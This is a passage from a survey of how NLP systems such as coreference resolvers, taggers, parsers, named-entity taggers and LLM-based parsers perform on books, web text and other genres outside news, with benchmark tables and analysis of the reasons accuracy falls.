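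| Corpus | Contents | Tokens per document | Mention distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | News, broadcasts and other short texts, in parts | 467 | 140 |
| LongtoNotes | OntoNotes with the parts rejoined | 674 | 371 |
| LitBank | Openings of literary works | 2,105 | 480 |
| WikiCoref | Wikipedia articles | 1,996 | 1,013 |
| MovieCoref | Screenplays | 22,423 | 7,672 |
| BookCoref, test set | Three whole books | 76,419 | 34,880 |

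Rejoining the parts of OntoNotes documents made them only 44% longer but multiplied the mention distance by 2.7, so splitting the texts had removed many of the longest links. LitBank and WikiCoref documents are about the same length, but the mention distance is twice as great in WikiCoref. LitBank had become the standard test for long documents, but it covers only about the first 2,000 tokens of each work.

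Longer texts also refer to each character more times. *How to Evaluate Coreference in Literary Texts?* (2024) counts an average of 4.1 mentions per person or thing in OntoNotes and 83 in the French novel *Manon Lescaut*. In BookCoref's test books, the average is 359.

These books are *Animal Farm*, *Siddhartha* and *Pride and Prejudice*. Martinelli's team annotated the last two, reused earlier annotation of the first, and marked only references to characters. They ran each system on whole books, then on the same books cut into separate 1,500-token windows. Genre, author and annotation rules stayed the same, so any difference in results comes from length or from how length affects the scoring. To check the effect of scoring, they also ran the systems on whole books but scored the answers window by window.

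| System | Read and scored as whole books | Read as whole books, scored by window | Read and scored by window |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookNLP | 42.2 | 53.0 | 50.6 |
| Longdoc | 46.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Dual cache | 42.5 | 63.7 | 64.8 |
| Maverick-xl | 41.2 | 54.3 | 66.5 |
| Longdoc, trained on books | 67.0 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Dual cache, trained on books | 52.5 | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| Maverick-xl, trained on books | 61.0 | 73.4 | 82.2 |

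Every system did worse on whole books, even after training on 50 other books. After that training, Maverick-xl scored 21 points lower on whole books than on windows of text. It lost about nine of those points when it had to read a whole book, and the other 12 when Martinelli and colleagues scored its answers across the whole book.

The scoring effect is partly a quirk of the measure, CoNLL F1, which averages three scores. Suppose an author mentions a heroine 1,000 times. A system links the mentions correctly within each tenth of the book, but treats her as a new person at the start of every tenth. It produces ten groups of 100 mentions.

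- MUC, which counts links between mentions, gives 99.5, because only nine of the 999 necessary links are missing.
- B³, which checks each mention's group, gives 18.2, because each group contains only a tenth of the heroine's mentions.
- CEAF, which pairs each real person with at most one of the system's groups, gives 3.3, because nine groups have no partner.

The average is 40, close to what the untrained systems scored on whole books. If each tenth of the book were scored separately, the same answers would get 100. That score would hide a serious error, since the system has split one heroine into ten, though 40 seems harsh for nine missing links. Martinelli and colleagues found the same gap between metrics in real results, with MUC above 79 for every system on whole books and CEAF as low as 2.4.

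The method used to create the training data supports the idea that keeping identities consistent is the hard part. A program linked the names in each book to a list of its characters, and a language model checked the links. A coreference system then worked through small windows of text, adding pronouns and descriptions such as *his sister*. Because every group had a name from the list, the program could join the windows reliably. This method scored 80.5 on whole test books, while the best existing system, which had no list, scored 46.6.

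The test covers only three famous books, and Martinelli and colleagues couldn't include large generative models because they had a single graphics card. In *NovelCR*, Tong and Wang (2025) used a larger collection of annotated novels in English and Chinese and also found a large gap between the best systems and people.

### Newer coreference results

The 2026 competition that Novák and colleagues organized included large language models, and its results show that length alone doesn't predict a system's score. The organizers defined the range of a person or thing as the number of words between its first and last mention, and reported the 95th percentile for each corpus, which only 5% of ranges exceed. That percentile is 663 words in the Czech translation of the *Journal* stories, 8,708 in a set of long extracts from Dutch novels, and 11,583 in French novels.

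| System | *Journal* in Czech | Dutch novels | French novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorPipe, seven networks combined | 79.3 | 74.7 | 82.5 |
| LatticeNLP, fine-tuned language model | 72.8 | 77.4 | 80.2 |
| UWB, fine-tuned language model | 75.8 | 66.1 | 60.5 |
| PortNLP, fine-tuned language model | 71.5 | 72.9 | 54.9 |
| Stanza, a widely used toolkit | 74.0 | 60.0 | 64.5 |

CorPipe and LatticeNLP scored higher on the French novels than on the translated news, but the two datasets differ in language, genre and annotation rules as well as length. The French annotators marked only certain kinds of things, such as people, places and vehicles, which may have made the task easier. The other three systems scored between nine and 17 points lower on the novels than on the news, and this difference between systems is harder to attribute to the data. Novák and colleagues also sorted individual documents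 by range. LatticeNLP's score held steady on the longest-range documents while UWB's fell by roughly 15 points, although the two systems had almost the same overall average.

Both systems are built mainly on the language model Gemma 3 27B. UWB's could take in 55,000 tokens at a time, but its builders processed the longest texts in overlapping windows to save money. LatticeNLP worked through every document six sentences at a time, with an input limit of 3,072 tokens. It still got good results, so a model's input limit is a poor guide to how well a system built on it will follow characters through a novel.

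Another entry, Landcore, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 instructions and a few examples from each corpus, with no further training. It averaged 46.2 across 27 corpora, below the organizers' simple baseline of 54.5. But on the French test novels, its 95th-percentile range of 3,575 words was closer to the annotators' 4,435 than any other system's. UWB's range was 9,370 words, and CorPipe's was much too short. Landcore's low average partly reflects how hard it is to learn each corpus's annotation rules from a few examples, so it doesn't only measure how well the model understood the stories.

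## Tagging and parsing accuracy outside the news

Genre has a large effect on the accuracy of taggers and parsers. Document length has little effect because they work on one sentence at a time. A tagger that gets 98% of the *Journal*'s words right may get 92% right in emails and only 67% in some collections of tweets. Researchers have measured these losses for over two decades but have found them harder to explain.

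### The generalization gap

The generalization gap, the measure applied earlier to sentence splitters, also works for parsers. Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, calculated it with 100 − F1 as the error:

gap = (error on new text − error on the *Journal*) / error on the *Journal*

Their best parser without pretraining scored 93.27 on the *Journal* and 82.22 on the English Web Treebank. Its error was therefore 164% higher on web text (17.78) than on news (6.73).

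Fried and colleagues trained four parsers on the *Journal* alone. The two older ones, the Berkeley parser and BLLIP, rely on statistics about grammar rules and words. The other two are neural networks. The in-order parser builds a tree step by step, using the phrases it has already built to choose each step, while the chart parser scores each possible phrase separately. The last row shows the chart parser with BERT added, a network pretrained on books and Wikipedia.

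| Parser | *Journal* | Brown | Biomedical abstracts | Web | Gap on the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Berkeley | 90.1 | 84.6 | 79.1 | 77.4 | 128% |
| BLLIP | 91.5 | 85.9 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 136% |
| In-order | 91.5 | 85.6 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 145% |
| Chart | 93.3 | 88.0 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 164% |
| Chart with BERT | 95.6 | 93.1 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 159% |

Before BERT, the parser with the widest gap was also the best on every kind of text. If an improvement cuts error from 10 to 8 on the news and from 22 to 20 on the web, the relative gap rises from 120% to 150%, even though the new parser is better on both. BLLIP and the in-order parser have almost the same *Journal* score and similar gaps, so there is little sign that neural networks handle new genres worse than older statistical methods do.

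BERT cut the chart parser's error by more than a third both on the web, from 17.78 to 11.28, and on the *Journal*, from 6.73 to 4.36. The error on the web therefore remained about 2.6 times the error on the *Journal*. This surprised Fried and colleagues, since a network trained on a wide range of text might be expected to help most outside the news. They suggest one reason is that they kept adjusting BERT while training on the *Journal*'s trees, which may have tied it more closely to news.

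The gap held steady on the web but changed elsewhere. On Brown, which is mostly fiction, the chart parser's gap shrank from 78% to 58%, but on biomedical abstracts it widened from 157% to 186%. Fried and colleagues think the benefit may depend on how closely a text resembles the data BERT was trained on. That data, books and Wikipedia, is closer to Brown than to molecular biology. In Chinese, the in-order parser's gap on broadcast conversations widened from 98% to 195%, even though its score there rose by eight points.

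F1 also gives credit for partly correct trees. With BERT, the chart parser got the whole tree right for 55% of *Journal* sentences, 42% of web sentences and 17% of biomedical ones. The web figure understates the parser's difficulty with web text, because web sentences are shorter and offer fewer chances for error.

### Gildea's test on Brown

*Corpus Variation and Parser Performance* (Gildea, 2001) gives an early and much-cited measurement of parsing accuracy outside the news. *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006) reproduces its figures, which cover sentences of up to 40 words.

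| Training text | Test text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal* | *Journal* | 86.4 |
| *Journal* | Brown | 80.6 |
| Brown | Brown | 84.0 |
| Both | Brown | 84.3 |

Testing on Brown instead of the *Journal* lowered the score by 5.8 points, a 43% increase in error. Training on Brown recovered 3.4 of those points, so a little over half of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test text. The other 2.4 points may reflect the difficulty of Brown, whose fiction, humour and biography vary more than a newspaper does. Brown also provided only about half as many training sentences as the *Journal*, but adding the whole *Journal* training set to the Brown sentences raised the score by only 0.3 points.

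Another group repeated the experiment with a different parser and got almost the same loss. By 2006, the widely used Charniak parser had reached an F-score of 89.7 on the *Journal* but 82.9 on Brown, where its error was 66% higher. McClosky and colleagues described a concern that parsers had been tuned too finely to one newspaper, then recovered much of the loss by also training a parser on its own analyses of unannotated news.

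### The 2012 web parsing competition

Brown's texts had passed through publishers, but in 2012 Petrov and McDonald ran a competition on text that mostly hadn't, taken from the English Web Treebank. Eleven groups submitted 20 systems, which they could train on 30,060 parsed *Journal* sentences and large amounts of raw web text, but not on parsed web text. The test consisted of newsgroup posts, reviews of local businesses and pages from Yahoo! Answers.

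Eight entries produced phrase trees and 12 were dependency parsers, which link each word to the word it depends on and label the link, such as subject or object. The table shows the phrase-tree results. The baseline is the older Berkeley parser, trained only on the *Journal*, and the winner is a system by the DCU-Paris13 team.

| | *Journal* | Newsgroups | Reviews | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
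| Words absent from the training text | 11.5% | 23.1% | 29.5% | 27.7% |
| Baseline, tags correct | 97.1% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Baseline, F1 | 88.2 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 75.9 |
| Winner, tags correct | 97.5% | 93.4% | 92.9% | 91.6% |
| Winner, F1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 84.0 | 82.2 |

The best parsers in both tracks scored between 80% and 84% on web text. Tagging, which many considered solved, was accurate for only about 90% of words. The winner had a narrower gap than the baseline, 74% against 94% on average, so work on web text did more than raise all scores equally.

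In the dependency track, a parser's rank on the *Journal* was an unreliable guide to its rank on the web. The DCU-Paris13 entry linked and labelled 83.5% of web words correctly, the best result among the 12 entries, but came seventh on the *Journal*. The system that led on the *Journal* came fourth on the web, though less than a percentage point behind DCU-Paris13. Petrov and McDonald acknowledge that better *Journal* parsers were generally better web parsers too. They suspected that this was an artefact of the many entries that combined several parsers, which tends to improve accuracy on any kind of text.

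Seven years later, Fried and colleagues' in-order parser with BERT scored 89.6 on the same three genres, against 83.5 for the 2012 winner, a 37% reduction in error. Like the 2012 winner, it was trained without any parsed web text.

### Plank's taggers

Plank asked in 2016 whether newer taggers had solved the problem. She trained two taggers on the same *Journal* sections: TnT, a statistical tagger from 2000, and a neural tagger that reads both words and individual letters. To compare collections with different tagsets, she reduced all the tags to a small common set, so the taggers didn't have to tell singular nouns from plural ones.

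| Test text | Unknown words | TnT | Neural tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal* | 20% | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| Answers | 27% | 90.1% | 91.9% |
| Emails | 29% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| Tweets, Foster's collection | 28% | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| Tweets, Gimpel's collection | 52% | 66.0% | 67.2% |

The neural tagger made about one mistake in every two *Journal* sentences and more than one in every sentence of the answers. Its error rate on the answers was nearly four times its rate on the *Journal*. On Gimpel's tweets it was 15 times as high, and sixteen years of progress had gained only about a point. Both taggers did poorly on the same texts, and their scores had a correlation of 0.95 across all the test sets, which included texts in other languages. Because the two methods are so different, the most likely cause of these shared failures is the *Journal* text used to train both.

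### Five new genres in 2022

Web text was still the main alternative to news when Yang and colleagues built a new test treebank. It has 1,000 sentences from each of five sources: conversations about Wikipedia topics, Reddit posts, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, books from Project Gutenberg, and Amazon reviews. They trained parsers on the *Journal* and tested them on these texts and on older treebanks, including one of telephone conversations. The scores below are for the chart parser that Fried and colleagues also used.

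| Test text | Unknown words | Phrases per sentence | F1 without BERT | F1 with BERT | Gap with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal* | 3% | 18.3 | 93.1 | 95.7 | – |
| Law | 7% | 20.2 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 86% |
| Forum | 6% | 20.4 | 78.6 | 87.0 | 204% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 26% | 21.8 | 81.4 | 86.6 | 214% |
| Dialogue | 6% | 12.5 | 79.1 | 86.3 | 221% |
| Literature | 11% | 18.6 | 76.0 | 86.3 | 222% |
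| Telephone conversations | 4% | 9.3 | 76.1 | 84.5 | 263% |
| Reviews | 7% | 11.7 | 76.2 | 84.3 | 267% |

Yang and colleagues describe the largest increase in error as "over 370%", but that figure is the new error as a percentage of the old one. The increase is about 270% by Fried and colleagues' definition.

Among the new genres, BERT helped most with law and literature. It halved the error on legal text, perhaps because it was trained partly on Wikipedia, which is also formal explanatory prose. It reduced the error on reviews by only about a third.

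The method of annotation may slightly inflate the chart parser's scores. Linguistics students corrected drafts from a program based on that parser, and people correcting a draft tend to leave doubtful cases unchanged. With BERT, the chart parser and the in-order parser scored within about 0.3 points of each other on every older treebank, but the chart parser led by 0.5 to 1.3 points on all five new ones, as one would expect if the drafts had influenced the reference trees. This difference is too small to change the ranking of the genres much.

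Taggers and parsers have done poorly on reviews in all of these comparisons. In 2012, the baseline tagger did worse on business reviews than on newsgroups or answers. In 2016, Plank's neural tagger was only 87–88% accurate on two sets of reviews, grouped by the writers' age, although they had about as few unknown words as the *Journal*'s own test text. In 2022, Amazon reviews had the lowest parsing score of any genre. Part of the reason is that an average review sentence has 11.7 phrases, so one mistake lowers F1 more than it would in a longer sentence. Multiplying each genre's error by its phrases per sentence gives roughly 1.8 wrong phrases in a review sentence, 2.6 in a forum or literary sentence and 0.8 in a *Journal* sentence. Reviews are therefore the hardest text per phrase but not per sentence. Someone who parses reviews to find out what customers disliked would still get more than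 twice as many errors per sentence as in *Journal* text.

### Eight unusual genres in 2023

Yang and colleagues trained on news alone. One remedy is to train on many genres, and Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works in *GENTLE*. They trained Stanza, a widely used language toolkit, on the 12 genres of GUM, which include news, fiction, conversation and Reddit posts. On new texts from those genres, it linked and labelled 87.2% of words correctly, compared with 87.5% on the news portion alone. News had no special advantage once the parser had also learned from other genres.

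They then tested it on eight genres chosen to be as different from GUM as possible, and the score fell to 72.4%, a gap of 120% from the news. A second person also annotated about 10% of the corpus, taken from the openings of documents, so the parser's errors can be compared with human disagreement.

| Genre | Unknown words | Parser, whole texts | Parser, openings | Second annotator, openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
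| Threat letters | 5% | 82.8 | 85.6 | 90.5 |
| Esports commentary | 8% | 78.8 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| Medical notes | 22% | 77.6 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Legal documents | 17% | 74.0 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Poetry | 11% | 71.7 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| Dictionary entries | 11% | 70.8 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Mathematical proofs | 24% | 65.6 | 50.7 | 83.6 |
| Course syllabuses | 24% | 59.9 | 81.1 | 89.5 |
| All | | 72.4 | 76.2 | 84.7 |

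On the openings, the parser disagreed with the reference on 23.8% of words and the second annotator on 15.3%. Disagreement between trained people is therefore as large as a good part of the parser's apparent error. The second annotations hadn't gone through the automatic checks that the reference had, so careful people might agree more often. Proofs are a clear exception, because people annotated them about as well as they did legal text, while the parser got half the words wrong.

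The two parser columns aren't strictly comparable, because Stanza received the correct tokens for the openings but had to tokenize the whole texts itself. This hurt its scores most in syllabuses, which are full of bullets, numbering and abbreviations such as *TBD*. The corpus is also small, with 2,000 to 2,500 tokens per genre from two to five documents, so one unusual document can move a score by several points.

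### Why accuracy falls

Unknown words are the easiest explanation to measure, and there is some evidence for it. A tagger that has never seen *kettle* has to guess its tag from the spelling and the neighbouring words. Across Plank's ten test sets, accuracy tended to be lower where more words were unknown (a correlation of −0.70), but she warned that a few extreme cases might be responsible. Three of the sets were in Danish, Portuguese and Swedish, where about 90% of the words were unknown to a tagger trained on English, and Gimpel's tweets were another outlier. Without these four, the correlation was 0.23, which is in the opposite direction and isn't statistically significant. Six test sets are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but they don't support one. The figures from Aoyama and colleagues follow a similar pattern. Across their eight genres, the correlation between unknown words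 and parsing accuracy also works out at about −0.70, but it weakens to about −0.30 without proofs and syllabuses.

Comparisons between particular genres make the case weaker still. Yang and colleagues found 7% unknown words in both legal text and reviews, yet the parser with BERT scored 92 on one and 84 on the other. Biomedical abstracts had 26% and scored higher than reviews. (These rates can't be set beside those of other studies. The *Journal*'s own test text has 3% unknown words by Yang and colleagues' count, 11.5% by Petrov and McDonald's and 20% by Plank's, so they must have counted differently.)

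In 2012, reviews had the most unknown words of the three test genres, but the baseline parser did worst on answers. Petrov and McDonald attributed this to grammar, because the answers contain many questions and imperatives, which are rare in the *Journal*. The results are consistent with unknown words mainly causing tagging errors, since the baseline's tagging was weakest on reviews, and unfamiliar constructions mainly causing parsing errors. The organisers also supplied almost two million raw sentences of reviews and only 27,274 of answers, so entrants had far more material for adapting to reviews. That may be why the winner's scores differed more between the two genres than the baseline's did, but it can't explain why the baseline, which used no web text, was worse on answers.

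To test the role of grammar more directly, Yang and colleagues measured how far each test text differed from the *Journal* in its words, word sequences and grammar rules, then compared these distances with the parsers' scores. Differences in larger grammatical patterns, such as whole rules and chains of nested phrases, tracked the scores more closely than differences in vocabulary did. Telephone conversations show this most clearly. Only 4% of their words were unknown, but their grammar rules were the furthest from the *Journal*'s, and the parsers scored almost as low on them as on reviews. The analysis can't fully separate the causes, because a genre with unusual grammar is usually unusual in other ways too.

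Some of the constructions are easy to recognise. Syllabus lines such as *Week 3 - JavaScript Fundamentals* have no verb as the centre of the sentence, and an esports commentator strings events together without conjunctions. In literature, it is often hard to decide what a phrase belongs to. A sentence from James Joyce's *Ulysses* describes a bulldog with a gobbet of pig's knuckle between its molars, "through which rabid scumspittle dribbles". The in-order parser attached the final clause to the gobbet instead of the molars. *Scumspittle* is certainly an unknown word, but a reader who had never seen it would still attach the clause correctly, because spittle can dribble through the gaps between teeth.

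Typing errors seem to matter less than their reputation suggests, because edited text can be difficult too. Accuracy was slightly lower on Project Gutenberg books than on Reddit posts, and mathematical proofs were among the hardest texts that Aoyama and colleagues tried. None of these studies varied spelling alone, though, so they don't show how much typing errors reduce accuracy. In 2012, the five best phrase-tree entries came from the three teams that cleaned up or corrected the web text before parsing it. Those teams also combined parsers and learned from raw web text, so it's unclear how much the cleaning helped.

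The last source of error is the reference trees, which follow different annotation conventions in different corpora. The web treebank follows the newer rules for tokens and noun phrases, so Petrov and McDonald had entrants train on the OntoNotes version of the *Journal*. This choice affects the measured gap between news and web text. The older Berkeley parser, trained on the OntoNotes version, scored 88.2 on the *Journal* and an average of 77.1 on three web genres, so its error rate was 94% higher on the web. Trained on the original version, in Fried and colleagues' experiment, it scored 90.1 on the *Journal* and 77.4 on the whole web treebank, an increase in error of 128%. The web scores were nearly identical, so most of the difference comes from the *Journal* score, which was higher with the original trees and a larger training set.

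Conventions can also favour one type of parser. The 2012 competition's dependency answers came from the conversion program that misread many web lists. A phrase-tree parser whose output went through the same program repeated its mistakes and got credit for them. A parser trained directly on dependencies could not learn those mistakes, because the program seldom made them on the *Journal*. Two points of a gap between parsers may therefore come from misread lists in the answer key, and the final score would not show this.

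Annotators disagree even when no faulty program is involved. Aoyama and colleagues give the example of *410 U.S. 113*, a citation that identifies a case by volume and page. One annotator treated the case number as the main element and the other chose the volume. Both analyses are reasonable, but a parser loses points if its analysis of this legal convention differs from the reference annotation.

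### Language models as parsers

Large language models are trained on huge amounts of text, including reviews, forum posts and poems, so they might be expected to have no particular bias toward news. They can also parse without being trained for the task, by writing out each word's grammatical link when a user gives them a sentence and a list of labels. Studies from 2024 and 2025 found that models handled simple grammatical patterns but still had trouble producing complete dependency trees.

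In *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models*, Adel, Alhafni and Habash (2026) compared four models with CamelParser, a specialised parser. Their treebank has 13 genres, from classical odes to online news. They tested each model once with instructions only and once with ten worked examples, which were the training trees closest in spelling to the test sentence. The figures are the percentages of words that each system linked and labelled correctly when given the correct tokens.

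| System | Instructions only | With ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.3 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-Next | 26.9 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3 | 88.2 |
| CamelParser 2.1 | 89.3 | – |

Gemini came within about a point of the specialised parser when given examples, but was 11 points behind without them. The examples used for the test sentences covered about two-thirds of the training treebank, so someone still has to annotate thousands of sentences by hand. Gemini also needed about 18 hours for a test set that an earlier version of CamelParser finished in eight seconds. When the models had to divide the raw text into tokens themselves, Gemini sometimes inserted words that weren't there, including English ones. These insertions made up 56% of its tokenization errors in a sample of 500 sentences.

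The scores by genre are more informative than the averages. CamelParser 2.0 and 2.1 use the same trained network and differ only in that version 2.0 requires each input to have a single main element, or root, while version 2.1 allows several. Many inputs in the treebank have more than one root because they contain more than one sentence or independent clause.

| Genre | CamelParser 2.0 | CamelParser 2.1 | Gemini 3 Flash with examples |
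|---|---|---|---|
| Online news | 90.1 | 90.1 | 88.3 |
| Online comments | 86.5 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| *Sara*, a modern novel | 84.5 | 87.8 | 83.7 |
| New Testament | 84.7 | 90.1 | 89.1 |
| Old Testament | 87.4 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| Quran | 82.7 | 90.1 | 92.2 |
| Classical odes | 77.3 | 77.6 | 83.3 |
| Average of 13 genres | 87.2 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

The single-root rule lowered accuracy by more than seven points on the Quran but had no effect on news. Anyone who had tuned the parser on news would have had no reason to question the rule, and might have blamed archaic vocabulary for the lower accuracy on scripture. In this case, at least, a programmer could change the rule without training the parser on any new sentences.

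Gemini's score on news is the same as its average over all 13 genres. This suggests that a system with some access to each genre won't necessarily do best on news, as Aoyama and colleagues also found with GUM. It doesn't prove that language models have closed the generalization gap, because both Gemini's examples and CamelParser's training trees came from the genres in the test. Gemini's lead on the odes and the Quran is harder to interpret, because these are among the most studied texts in Arabic and the model's training data may include traditional grammatical commentary on them.

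Adel and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with a different annotation scheme. On 1,963 test sentences from Arabic newswire, Gemini with examples linked and labelled 85.2% of words correctly under the Columbia scheme, which has eight labels. On a version of the same test set in the Universal Dependencies scheme, which has more labels and attaches some words differently, it scored 64.2%, even though it was given the correct tokens this time. It also had to produce tags and grammatical features in the same answer, which may have lowered its score. Still, the 21-point drop is larger than the difference between news and any other genre in the table above, and the genre had not changed.

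## Names, coreference and discourse outside the news

Researchers also used news to test systems on tasks that concern meaning, such as finding names, working out what a pronoun refers to and recognising that one sentence explains another. These systems have learned largely from news too. Genres are harder to compare on these tasks than in parsing, because each corpus has its own rules about what annotators should mark. The Arabic parsing results showed that a change of rules can lower a score more than a change of genre.

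The multi-genre corpus GUM reduces this problem. Its annotators mark the same texts for grammar, names, coreference and discourse, and by 2024 it covered 16 genres. Researchers have converted some of its annotation to the rules of the news-based corpora, so they can compare genres under nearly the same rules.

### Names

Named entity recognition finds the names in a text and sorts them into types. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, give the example *U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad*, in which *U.N.* is an organisation, *Ekeus* a person and *Baghdad* a location. A fourth type covers all other names, including adjectives such as *Italian*. Their 2003 competition took its English text from Reuters news stories, with training data from late August 1996 and test data from that December. A system got credit for a name only if it marked exactly the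 right words and chose the right type. The best of the 16 entries reached an F1 of 88.8, and CoNLL-2003 remained a standard test for almost 20 years.

A tagger trained on 1996 news might fail on later text because the names have changed or because the text is a different kind of writing. To isolate the first cause, *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (Liu and Ritter, 2022) used Reuters stories from 5 to 7 December 2020, 24 years after almost all the original test stories. Liu and Ritter labelled the new stories by the original rules, trained more than 20 taggers on the 1996 text and tested each on the original and new test stories.

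Older designs did much worse on the 2020 news than on the 1996 news. One recurrent network's F1 fell by 20%, and the 2005 Stanford tagger's fell by 13%. Flair, a stronger network from 2018, fell from 92.5 to 87.3, a 68% increase in error. But RoBERTa and the three-billion-parameter version of T5, both pretrained transformers, scored slightly higher on the 2020 news.

Two decades of tuning to a single test set could also explain the older taggers' losses. To check this, Liu and Ritter divided the 1996 stories at random into new training and test sets. Taggers that suited only the original test set should have done worse on the new one, but nearly all did better. The age of the pretraining text was a better explanation. ELMo, a network pretrained on news from 2007 to 2011, lost 5.7% on the 2020 stories. When Liu and Ritter pretrained it on news from 2016 to 2019, it lost only 1.4%, presumably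 because that text contained more of the recent names. The labelled examples dated from 1996 in both cases, so a tagger can apparently learn what a name looks like from old labelled news and learn newer names from unlabelled text.

The 2020 stories came from the same news agency and followed similar conventions. Other genres cause larger losses, even for modern systems. *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (2022) compares the F1 scores of three popular toolkits on the genres in OntoNotes.

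| Text | Stanza | spaCy | Spark NLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (broadcast, magazine and newswire) | 90.4 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| Broadcast conversation | 88.4 | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| Web text | 81.2 | 82.8 | 80.1 |
| Telephone calls | 76.7 | 71.2 | 78.4 |

All three toolkits did nearly as well on broadcast conversation as on news, so speech alone isn't the obstacle. On telephone calls, however, spaCy's error was about three times as high as on news. OntoNotes' training portion also includes web text and telephone calls. If the toolkits' taggers were trained on all of it, as is usual, a tagger trained only on news would probably lose more accuracy outside the news.

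Taggers also do much worse on social media than on newswire. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017) gives two possible reasons, that more of the names may be new to the tagger or that the names may appear in unfamiliar contexts. The second reason may also explain some errors in novels. According to *Protagonists' Tagger in Literary Domain* (2021), spaCy's ready-made tagger found 80% of the references to people in a set of novels, but it labelled the heroine of *Emma* an organisation and *Dorian*, in *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, a nationality or a religious or political group. Emma is a common first name that was almost certainly in the tagger's training data, so the context is a likelier cause than the name. *Dorian* also refers to an ancient Greek people, which may explain the other error.

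A genre that is hard for one task can be easy for another. The mathematical proofs in *GENTLE* were hard to parse, but a system trained on GUM to find named and unnamed things reached an F1 of 82.7 on them, compared with 68.6 on GUM's news. Over 96% of the things mentioned in the proofs are abstract, and many are variables such as *x*, which are easy to find and classify.

### Coreference

In *Maria lost her keys because she was in a hurry*, a coreference system should put *Maria*, *her* and *she* in one group. The book-length tests described earlier measure how well systems handle long texts, while *OntoGUM* (Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes, 2021) tests genre by running systems developed for OntoNotes on 12 genres from GUM. OntoNotes is broader than CoNLL-2003, since only about 30% of it is newswire.

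The two corpora originally followed different rules. GUM's annotators may link *a farm* to an earlier mention of the same place, for instance, whereas OntoNotes doesn't allow a phrase with *a* or *an* to refer back to anything. *Anatomy of OntoGUM* (2021), a companion paper by the same researchers, explains how a program removed such links. Three annotators, including a member of the original OntoNotes project, annotated three of the documents from scratch by OntoNotes' rules. After settling their disagreements, they found only eight conversion errors in 371 expressions, so differences in the rules can explain little of the drop in scores.

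The best system of the time, which used a pretrained network called SpanBERT, scored 79.6 on OntoNotes and 64.6 on the converted GUM texts, a 74% increase in error. A system of hand-written rules fell from 57.8 to 39.7. The rule-based system had no training data to memorise, but it relied on part-of-speech tags and name labels from software biased towards newswire. The table shows the SpanBERT system's score on each genre. The last column gives the share of pronouns among the expressions the system should have grouped, calculated from Zhu and colleagues' counts.

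| Genre | Score | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Video blogs | 73.3 | 66% |
| Interviews | 68.2 | 45% |
| Conversations | 68.0 | 69% |
| Political speeches | 67.0 | 40% |
| Biographies | 66.4 | 34% |
| Fiction | 64.8 | 61% |
| Academic articles | 62.2 | 21% |
| Travel guides | 62.1 | 22% |
| Reddit posts | 61.7 | 55% |
| News | 60.6 | 19% |
| How-to guides | 57.4 | 47% |
| Textbooks | 55.5 | 34% |

Pronouns are usually easier to detect and link than nouns. The system also received speaker labels where GUM had them, which makes it easier to link one speaker's uses of *I*. Video bloggers talk about themselves at length, so their unedited speech was the easiest genre, though it is quite unlike anything in OntoNotes. Zhu and colleagues warn that the speaker labels make the scores somewhat optimistic, because real applications seldom have them.

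Pronouns explain only part of the pattern. Across the 12 genres, the correlation between the share of pronouns and the score is about 0.5. Reddit posts and how-to guides have many pronouns but low scores. In how-to guides, the system missed nearly half of the expressions it should have marked. Some genres also have small samples, such as the video blogs, with about 5,000 words.

The low score on news is surprising for a system trained partly on newswire. GUM's news consists of recent Wikinews articles, and only 19% of the relevant expressions in them are pronouns. To group the rest, a system has to make connections such as recognising that a company's name and *the carmaker* refer to the same thing. Zhu and colleagues cite Moosavi and Strube, who found that the expressions to be linked in OntoNotes' test texts share much of their vocabulary with those in its training texts. A system can therefore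 do well on OntoNotes partly by memorising word pairs, which helps less with news about other people and companies. A different system, trained on GUM itself, also scored lower on GUM's news (55.6) than on the whole GUM test set (66.1), so news seems to be a difficult genre for coreference.

That GUM-trained system averaged only 34.7 on GENTLE's unusual genres. It did best on threat letters (49.4), which are full of *I* and *you*, and worst on dictionary entries (9.7), which have few pronouns. Human annotators had trouble too. On the openings of the documents, a second annotator scored 73.5 against the reference, while the system scored 41.5.

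### How discourse parsing works

Discourse parsing identifies how the parts of a text fit together. In the sentence *The museum closed early because a pipe burst, but tickets remain valid*, a discourse parser first finds three units, which are roughly clauses. It links the second to the first as its cause, then links the third to that pair as a contrast. In Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), a parser continues until a single tree covers the whole document. For most links, it also marks one side as more central, as with the museum's closing rather than the burst pipe.

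Two large English corpora with this kind of annotation consist of *Journal* stories. The RST Discourse Treebank has complete trees for 385 stories, while the Penn Discourse Treebank marks individual relations in over 2,000 without building trees. For RST parsers, the span score measures whether the right units are grouped together, and the nuclearity score also requires the parser to identify the central side correctly. The relation score measures whether the type of link is correct, and the full score requires everything to be right.

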